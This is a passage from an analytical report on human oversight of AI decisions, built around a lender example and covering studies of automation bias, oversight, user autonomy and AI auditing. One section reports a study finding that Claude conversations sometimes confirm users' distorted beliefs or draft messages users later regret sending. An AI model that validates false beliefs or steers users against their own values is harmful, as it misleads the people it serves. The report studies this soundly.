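Participants did not follow the AI much. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following it every time. They also gave the fair AI's grades no more weight than the generic AI's, although the researchers had told them which AI they were using and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

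The AI still changed the outcome. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. An overseer can reject a lot of advice and still pass on its bias, because small influences in the same direction add up over many decisions.

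Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. They add that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when it agreed with them. Their regressions support only part of this. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices, but about as much with either AI as without one.

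Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call the habit of following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype *selective adherence*. They gave people a prediction about a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, which may have made the officials more cautious.

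People followed AI more in some of these experiments than in others. The tasks, payments and participants all differed, so it isn't possible to say which difference accounts for the results. The experiments give little evidence that reviewers will recognise biased advice and correct for it.

### When people improve on an AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper gives the differences between them in standard deviations, which makes scores from different tasks comparable.

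On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. When people chose among fixed options, as the loan officer does, that shortfall was 0.27. More than 95 per cent of the systems left the final decision to a person.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

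Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another reason, as the loan officer calculation shows, is that when an AI is accurate, its overseer has few errors to correct and many chances to overturn a correct decision. As AI systems improve, more tasks will probably fall into this second group, unless overseers improve too.

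Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. The averages also measure only performance. An officer who doesn't improve the lender's accuracy might still hear an applicant's objection or explain a refusal to her. But the finding that people did better with AI than alone is evidence against removing the software and going back to unaided officers.

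### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

The most common proposal for helping overseers is to show them why the AI reached its result. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. They suggest that researchers move on to other questions, such as which parts of a task to give to people.

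An average effect of zero can combine help in some experiments with harm in others. *Trusting the Tool* reports earlier findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. At the lender, if an explanation mentions a debt of 9,000, the officer can check that figure against the credit bureau's record. It is much harder to check an explanation that part-time work lowers the score, which may only sound convincing.

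Gaudeul and colleagues' participants saw how the AI graded each characteristic, including gender. The display for the generic AI might give a man two plus signs and a woman two minus signs. Although this made the bias visible, participants' choices still shifted towards men. No group used the AI without these explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they helped a little, did nothing or made matters worse. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for fairness explanations in parole decisions.

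People may also need a chance to learn when they can rely on the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but not this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48. None of the papers had varied feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain these results.

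Feedback is hard to provide in lending because the lender learns only months or years later whether an approved borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. An officer could wrongly uphold refusals for an entire career without finding out. The lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants who miss the pass mark and see whether they repay, though some would default.

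Evidence on displays of uncertainty is also mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of confidence scores and of training for overseers as inconsistent. It cites a more successful approach, in which the AI offers a set of possible answers and the person must choose one of them. This raised accuracy on certain tasks by taking away some of the person's freedom to disagree, which is a drawback if the overseer is there to catch cases where every suggestion is wrong.

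### Judging the case first

An officer who has already seen a score of 24 may read the file looking for reasons to refuse. Zana Buçinca and co-authors tested ways to prevent this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. The measures, which they call *cognitive forcing*, include making people decide before they see the AI's advice. They reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the more effective designs less. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

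Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tried leaving out the AI's recommendation. They gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some participants had no AI. Others received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group had only the tools.

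The groups were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Participants who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Compared with people working without AI, their threshold, c, was 0.19 lower when they had only the recommendation and 0.34 lower when it came with an explanation. The threshold for participants who had the tools but no recommendation did not differ significantly from that of people working without AI.

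This threshold concerns themes in a word puzzle, not a loan officer's decision to overrule an AI. The parallel would be an officer who starts refusing applicants on weaker evidence, while the overall number of mistakes stays the same and nobody notices. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as vulnerable as novices, but their participants were members of the public, and the "experts" were those who knew more about the task. Professional loan officers might behave differently.

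Participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with one. At those rates, 1,000 loan files would take about 13.5 hours without recommendations and 8 hours with them. Participants were no more accurate without recommendations, so a lender that cared only about its error rate would have little reason to pay for the extra time.

If officers decide before seeing the AI's score and the software stores their initial judgment, the lender can also see how often the AI changes their minds, and for which applicants. This gives the lender some evidence of whether officers are judging files or confirming scores, although officers who know a score is coming may put little thought into their first answer.

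### Training, and fewer reviews

Wilson and colleagues tested something close to a common form of workplace training. Before looking at the candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, a sorting task of about five minutes that measures unconscious associations. Those who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job up to 13 per cent more often. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the researchers did not test whether the effect would last until the following week.

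Officers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers five hundred actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the person starts to approve everything. The paper's results come from modelling rather than an experiment on people.

Well-chosen reviews could help even an officer who never tires. Suppose the lender's software can pick out 200 of the 1,000 decisions for review, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. With the same rates as before, the officer catches 16 errors and wrongly reverses 3 correct decisions, leaving 37 errors instead of 49. If the extra time for each file raises the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent, 29 errors are left. The other 10 errors are in files that no officer opens, and those applicants lose a human review they may have been counting on. The method also fails if the software can't predict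 where its mistakes are likely to be.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes further ways to keep overseers alert. One is to plant known errors among the AI's outputs and see whether the overseer notices them. Others are to rotate people between tasks, including some without AI, and to ensure that an overseer doesn't benefit from approving the output, as a loan officer would if their bonus depended on how many files they closed per day.

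Planted errors would also let the lender measure the catch rate that the opening calculation depends on. It would need a fair number of them for a precise estimate. If an officer caught 20 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent. The lender would also have to remove the planted errors before they affected anyone, and the officer might resent the test.

### Oversight as cover for a flawed system

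If overseers catch so little, requiring them may do harm. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, yet the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because an agency can answer every criticism by pointing to the person who checks the results. The policies also let the agency and its supplier shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

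Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this shift with the term *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A possible example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to take over. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. The example is imperfect because federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture,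 and people's attention predictably fails when they watch a car drive itself for a long time.

Good logs can also make the loan officer a moral crumple zone. The lender's records prove that this officer accepted the score at 10:06. Unless the lender also recorded how many files were due that day, what warnings it had received about the model and how difficult an override was, the evidence will implicate the officer, who had the least influence over these conditions. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to the process does not ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for the system.

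Green proposes instead that agencies be required to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan. ZEW (2023), a German institute for economic research, draws a similar conclusion about the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act. It wants oversight to be tested, and if the tests show that overseers fail to prevent harm, nobody should rely on those overseers.

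### Can institutions design oversight that works?

Other writers accept much of the evidence but think better design could change the result. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and co-authors set out four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. An officer who can reverse a refusal but can't see which debts the model counted lacks access to the relevant facts. An officer who is exhausted after 400 files may lack control over their own conduct.

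The conditions help explain why adding a person so often achieves little, since many experiments and workplaces don't meet at least one of them. They are less useful for predicting when oversight will work. Most participants in the hiring experiment could see the files and were free to choose, but still followed the biased recommendations.

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes building distrust of human overseers into institutions. He argues that democracies use safeguards such as limited terms, joint decisions and outside review so that they don't have to rely on officials being wise and honest. A public authority could apply similar safeguards to people who oversee AI. At the lender, two officers might have to agree on a sample of refusals without seeing each other's answers, and someone outside their department could check the cases on which they differed. Both officers could still make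 the same mistake if they read the same misleading file.

The proposals from Green and his critics all need evidence that the overseers catch errors, but they differ over what should happen while that evidence is missing. Green would put the burden of providing it on the institution that wants to use the algorithm, which seems right where a wrong decision can leave someone without a home or an income. Only the institution can test whether its overseers catch errors, and it has little reason to do so if it is allowed to use the algorithm without testing.

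### What laboratory tasks leave out

To count errors, an experimenter has to know the right answer, such as whether a theme is present among 16 words. In a real office, people may disagree about what the correct decision would have been, especially where fairness is concerned. Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this disagreement makes it difficult to prove that automation bias influenced a particular decision. They think expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now.

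Experiments are also shorter than real oversight work. In Benk and Miller's study, the median participant took 35 minutes to judge 20 puzzles. The simulated AI was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, so participants encountered an error every few minutes. A loan officer whose AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time might go through many files without seeing an error, and could become careless. The officer might also learn the system's weaknesses over the years, which people don't have time to do in a short experiment.

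Experiments also usually leave out the employer. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants and found that they saw themselves as representing their company and put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A manager's attitude could therefore affect oversight, for better or worse, more than any improvement to the screen. Real officers can also telephone the applicant, ask a colleague or leave a difficult file until the next morning, which participants could not do.

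## What field data and surveys show about overseers, users and decision subjects

Workplace records show how often people override software, but rarely how often an override was warranted. In 2014, Polish job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change a profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors and a belief that the process was objective.

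### What an override rate leaves out

So few overrides may mean that staff were rubber-stamping the profiles, but good advice would also produce a low rate. Suppose officers at each of two lenders review 1,000 recommendations and override 10. At both lenders, nine overrides correct an error and one reverses a correct recommendation.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 10 | 10 |
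| Wrong recommendations before review | 12 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers corrected | 9 | 9 |
| Errors left after review | 4 | 192 |

The difference would show up in the 990 recommendations that officers accepted, not in the overrides, because nine in ten overrides are justified at both lenders. Someone who hasn't seen the scores could decide a random 200 of the accepted cases afresh, and would probably find at most one error at Lender A and about 39 at Lender B. Records of how long officers spent on each file and how much work an override took could then help explain why Lender B's officers missed so many errors.

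An override rate can also understate how much discretion people use. If an official changes the answers on a form until the software gives the result they want, the records show no override.

### A fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what overseers do when a score is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

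The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some families' scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen. Workers' decisions had changed after the software arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

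This finding is more encouraging for human oversight than most laboratory results, perhaps because the workers had heard the call and could look up the family's history themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, credits their access to this information with helping them make better-informed decisions. A loan officer who sees only the score of 24 and the figures behind it has much less information.

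The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. If a caller described a badly injured child, a worker would probably investigate whatever the score, and would override a mistakenly low one without suspecting a fault. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. "Wrong" here means only that the software miscalculated its own estimate; the study could not establish whether investigating a particular family was the right decision.

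De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the software did not significantly widen or narrow racial and socio-economic disparities in the workers' decisions. But in a study they cite of risk scores for American defendants awaiting trial, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. In Maryland, where human errors had made some sentencing recommendations incorrect, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

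### Approving what an AI agent does

People who use AI agents often oversee them too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before actions such as changing a file, unless the user has allowed them in advance. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of these requests.

A month earlier, the company had published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which compares new and experienced users. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

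Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. The EU's expert group would call this a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. The figures fit this account, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Neither rate measures how many harmful actions users let through.

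Programmers can often run tests to find a bad change and then undo it. But if a loan officer let an agent send refusals without asking first, interrupting the agent would come too late for applicants who had already received their letters.

### Skill after the software arrives

Overseers may also lose the ability to judge cases unaided, as Buijsman and colleagues feared. The best-known field evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

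The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This share fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. That 6-percentage-point drop is large, and the 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

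Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, and 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before the AI was introduced. If the software helps doctors as intended, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

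Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The doctors may have become less attentive when the AI was off, which could be easier to reverse. A trial could separate these explanations by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres and regularly testing all the doctors without it. A lender could do something similar by introducing scores at some branches first and having officers at every branch judge the same old files without them.

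### Handing personal decisions to a chatbot

People also use AI to make decisions about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

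A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each relevant conversation from none to severe on three scales: whether Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, whether the user was delegating moral judgments, and whether the user was handing over decisions or actions that depended on their values. If Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot, that counts as severe on the first scale. The third scale covers people who repeatedly ask what to write to a partner and then send Claude's words unchanged.

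Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no particular reason to go back and tell it.

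The ratings are rough. The model's rating was within one level of a person's in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones.

### Users' approval as a measure of autonomy

Users can be satisfied with an AI interaction without being in control of their decisions. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, apparently because the user hadn't noticed the distortion. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, and many of these users expressed regret.

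The share of rated interactions with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed or different people were leaving ratings and confiding more in it.

Their measure fits some philosophical accounts of autonomy better than others. Regret is close to the alienation in Christman's test. But the researchers had only what users typed, and couldn't first ask them to reflect, which Prunkl recommends. Including accurate beliefs makes sense if autonomy involves planning, as Vaassen holds.

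Oshana's account fits worst with the view of Sharma and colleagues, who hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By this standard, a woman whom every lender refuses is still empowered if she knows why and responds in her own way. That may be a reasonable standard for a study of chatbots, which don't control what their users can afford, but a lender could not use it to show that its refusals leave applicants' autonomy intact.

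### Scoring assistants on six behaviours

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistants with simulated users. It defines human agency as the capacity to wilfully shape one's future through action. The benchmark uses 3,000 test messages to check whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, declines to make important decisions for the user, encourages learning, and keeps social boundaries.

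A language model marks each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting points for faults. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a statistical result but doesn't want to be told the answer. A reply loses 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for a method that requires no thought from the student and 4 for asking no guiding questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, lost 18 points and scored the minimum of 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from later that year, suggested an experiment the student could try and scored 10.

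Across 25 models, support for agency was low to moderate and varied a lot between behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. The tests for that behaviour involve users with odd priorities, such as caring more about palindromes than money, and an assistant loses points for steering them back towards money. This scoring rule matches procedural accounts of autonomy.

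The test on important decisions fits those accounts less well. Suppose the refused loan applicant asks a chatbot whether to take an expensive loan elsewhere, and says she will do whatever it recommends. The test gives an assistant full marks only if it leaves the decision to her. On a procedural account, she might have good reasons to delegate the decision, and an assistant that refused would be overruling her. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't count deference as disempowering in itself. Laitinen and Sahlgren, who regard blind deference as a failure of autonomy, would be more likely to agree with the benchmark.

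Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about such cases and discourage treating the scores as an objective measure of agency. The benchmark also measures only assistants' replies to a single message from an invented user. The researchers recommend randomised trials to test whether the replies leave real people better able to run their lives.

### What decision subjects say

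Unlike people who choose to use a chatbot, most decision subjects have no say in which software assesses them. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) summarises research in which affected communities worried that child-welfare software lacked context, was opaque and would influence workers for the worse. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the same research found that people's sense of fair treatment depended partly on whether and how families and caseworkers were told about the risk scores. Many also distrusted the child-welfare system itself, which better software would not fix.

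In a 2018 study, Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical automated decisions, including loan refusals, that came with different styles of explanation. Participants raised concerns about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity, and the paper takes its title from one participant's objection to "reducing a human being to a percentage". The style of explanation affected how just a decision seemed mainly when people saw several styles side by side. A real applicant receives only one explanation, so her reaction may reveal little about whether the lender chose a good one.

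In a 2022 experiment by Paul Formosa and colleagues, people imagined a person or an AI making decisions about their healthcare. They generally preferred the person and saw the AI as dehumanising. Their sense of being treated with dignity depended more on who decided when the decision was a diagnosis, but more on the outcome when it was about who would get a scarce resource. A loan decision is closer to allocating a scarce resource, so an applicant who complains that a machine refused her might be almost as unhappy with a refusal from a person. That is a reason not to treat her complaint alone as evidence that human review would help her.

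### Autonomy comes ninth out of eleven

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of AI systems, each of which listed four ethical principles. Each person made 11 choices. Some participants imagined receiving medical treatment, some taking a course of education and some applying for a loan from a bank that used AI to assess their application.

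The researchers estimated a weight for each of 11 principles from these choices. Privacy came first at 0.226, followed by justice and fairness at 0.176 and transparency at 0.155. Dignity was seventh at 0.077, and freedom and autonomy ninth at 0.049. Solidarity came last and was the baseline, at 0. The model predicts that 56 per cent of people would choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise equal one offering solidarity. For freedom and autonomy, the figure is 51 per cent. In the loan scenario, justice and fairness came first.

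Individual preferences varied widely around the average. The largest of the four groups the researchers identified, with 47 per cent of participants, showed no clear preference except for responsibility, meaning that somebody answers for the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this group may trust institutions to handle the rest. Its members may also have found it tiring to compare lists of abstract words.

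The labels also make it hard to tell what people were ranking. The researchers took the principles from a review of ethical guidelines that lists redress and the ability to challenge a decision under justice and fairness, and explanations under transparency. Much of what protects an applicant's autonomy therefore falls under principles that people ranked highly, and "freedom and autonomy" covers the rest, such as consent and choice.

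### What experts fear and companies acknowledge

Experts also disagree about how much weight to give loss of autonomy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI risk specialists over three rounds, showing them each other's answers between rounds. One of the 24 risks in the survey was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce people's control over their lives.

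It was not among the five risks that the experts considered most severe over the next five years. If governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2030 is between 5 and 10 per cent. The study's examples of a catastrophe include more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. These estimates are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

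The severity scale is also a poor fit for autonomy. It covers ten kinds of harm, such as injury, financial loss and damage to civil rights or democracy, but not loss of control over one's own decisions. If millions of people gradually lost their say over credit, jobs and benefits, the harm would be hard to rate on this scale. Overreliance on AI, a related risk, ranked 20th of 24 by severity but 8th when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, which suggests that the scale misses something.

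Few large companies publicly acknowledge loss of human agency as a risk. For *Unmitigated?*, a companion study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that only 4 did so, none of them a bank or insurer. By comparison, 19 acknowledged problems with transparency and interpretability. The experts had rated companies that deploy AI as highly responsible for addressing loss of agency, at 4.2 out of 5. Companies may manage a risk without writing about it.

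### When people prefer what doesn't protect them

Surveys can establish whether people feel respected, which matters for self-authorization in Mackenzie's sense, but not whether a safeguard works. People may even like the more effective safeguards less, as Buçinca and co-authors found. Similarly, someone refused a loan may prefer a sympathetic phone call from an officer to a form listing the figures the lender used, even though only the form might show her that her records still include a loan she has repaid.

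A low rating for autonomy doesn't show that people can do without it. Participants in the study by Carroll and colleagues were choosing between imaginary banks, and none of them was refused anything. People may give little thought to a right of appeal in that situation but care about it a great deal once they need it, much as they do with insurance.

A lender could measure separately which arrangement refused applicants prefer and which protects them better. It could randomly assign them to three groups, offering one a call with an officer, another a chance to correct the recorded figures, and the third only the usual letter. After a month, it could ask all three groups how fairly they thought it had treated them, and have an outside reviewer count the wrong refusals reversed in each group. After the trial, the lender would have to offer the more effective arrangement to everyone it had refused.

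## What independent audits have achieved in practice

Outside audits have exposed faults in real systems, and developers have fixed some of them. How much an audit reveals depends on who pays the auditor, what the auditor may examine and who can read the result. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023, so it is an example of what can happen when auditing becomes routine.

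### Who audits, and who pays

A lender can have its own staff audit its scoring model or hire a firm to do it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls a hired firm's work a second-party audit, because the firm has a contract with the organisation it examines. Regulators can use legal powers to inspect a lender, as New York's did in the Apple Card case. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups can test a system without the company's cooperation. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites an outside audit of facial analysis software that found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

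Auditors who work without the company's cooperation can choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they rarely see internal files. A firm hired by the company sees more, but the company selects and pays it and can limit what it examines. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites precedents from other fields in which such ties compromised auditors and companies could use non-disclosure agreements to hide findings. At the lender, the contract might cover how the score is calculated but not the pass mark of 30, and might let the lender decide whether anyone else reads the report.

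Financial auditing has struggled with conflicts of interest for much longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It recommends that AI auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a set period before moving to or from a company they might audit. It also calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. New payment models would probably help most, since disclosure reveals a conflict without removing it. Lenders could, for example, pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire auditors.

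### An internal audit in five stages

Internal auditors are the least independent, but they can see everything and can start before a product is released. Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for them and illustrate it with a fictional consulting company that has two clients. One wants software that triggers a photo booth's camera when it detects a smile, and the other wants a tool that screens families for child abuse.

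1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the system is for, whom it might harm and which principles the company has promised to follow. A missed smile is an annoyance, while a wrong abuse score can separate a family or leave a child in danger. At the lender, this is the stage at which to ask what a wrong refusal costs an applicant.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors find out who built which part and interview them. They also begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, an engineering method that lists how a product could fail and what would follow. The lender's auditors would learn here who had set the pass mark and why.
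3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to gather the documents that the developers should have written. These include a *model card*, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a *datasheet*, which describes the training data. For the smile detector, the datasheet reveals that about 78 per cent of the people pictured were 45 or younger.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks from the earlier analysis. They then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. The lender's auditors might submit matched applications, or files with a repaid loan still on them.
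5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan for repairs with the engineers. A file of all the documents lets later reviewers reconstruct the main decisions. In the example, the photo booth can go ahead after changes such as more varied training data, while the company may cancel the abuse tool.

Raji and colleagues' procedure leaves the company to decide which systems to audit and how large a difference between groups is acceptable. A lender could therefore examine its chatbot thoroughly and never audit its credit model. The company and clients in their example are invented, so it illustrates the method but provides no evidence that internal audits stop harmful products. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and they present internal audits as one part of a wider system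 of checks.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

Auditors can test some claims just by using a system, but testing others requires access to its internals or the company's documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, which the table applies to the lender.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could learn at the lender |
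|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submits inputs and sees the outputs | That certain applications get wrong or unequal scores |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | How close a refusal was to an approval |
| White-box | Sees the whole model and can retrain it | Which features the model uses and how |
| Outside-the-box | Sees code, training data, documents and internal test results | Where a fault came from and whether the lender knew about it |

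With black-box access, an auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but failing to find one proves little. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a lender's software rejects some applications before the model scores them, the auditor sees only refusals. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place.

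With white-box access to the two-figure loan formula used earlier, anyone can see that it contains no term for an applicant's surname. A language model has no readable list of terms. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that it does not adapt. The tools for reading this activity are still unreliable, so the advantage of white-box access depends partly on better tools being developed.

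Access to documents and data already helps auditors. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. The auditors needed only access to the data, not special tools for reading a model. When auditors examine decisions about people, the files and outcomes probably matter more than a model's internal numbers, as they did in the Apple Card case.

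Companies object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work at the company's premises or run their tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model. Other industries already manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. The audit report has to describe whatever access the company grants, because finding no problem after a week of queries is much weaker evidence than finding none after a search of the company's records.

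### What 300 clean decisions prove

Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the lender's decisions at random, checks each one and finds no fault. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true fault rate is 0.99 per cent, the chance of finding no faults in 300 cases is 5 per cent. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. For any sample without faults, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. If the auditor finds one fault among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

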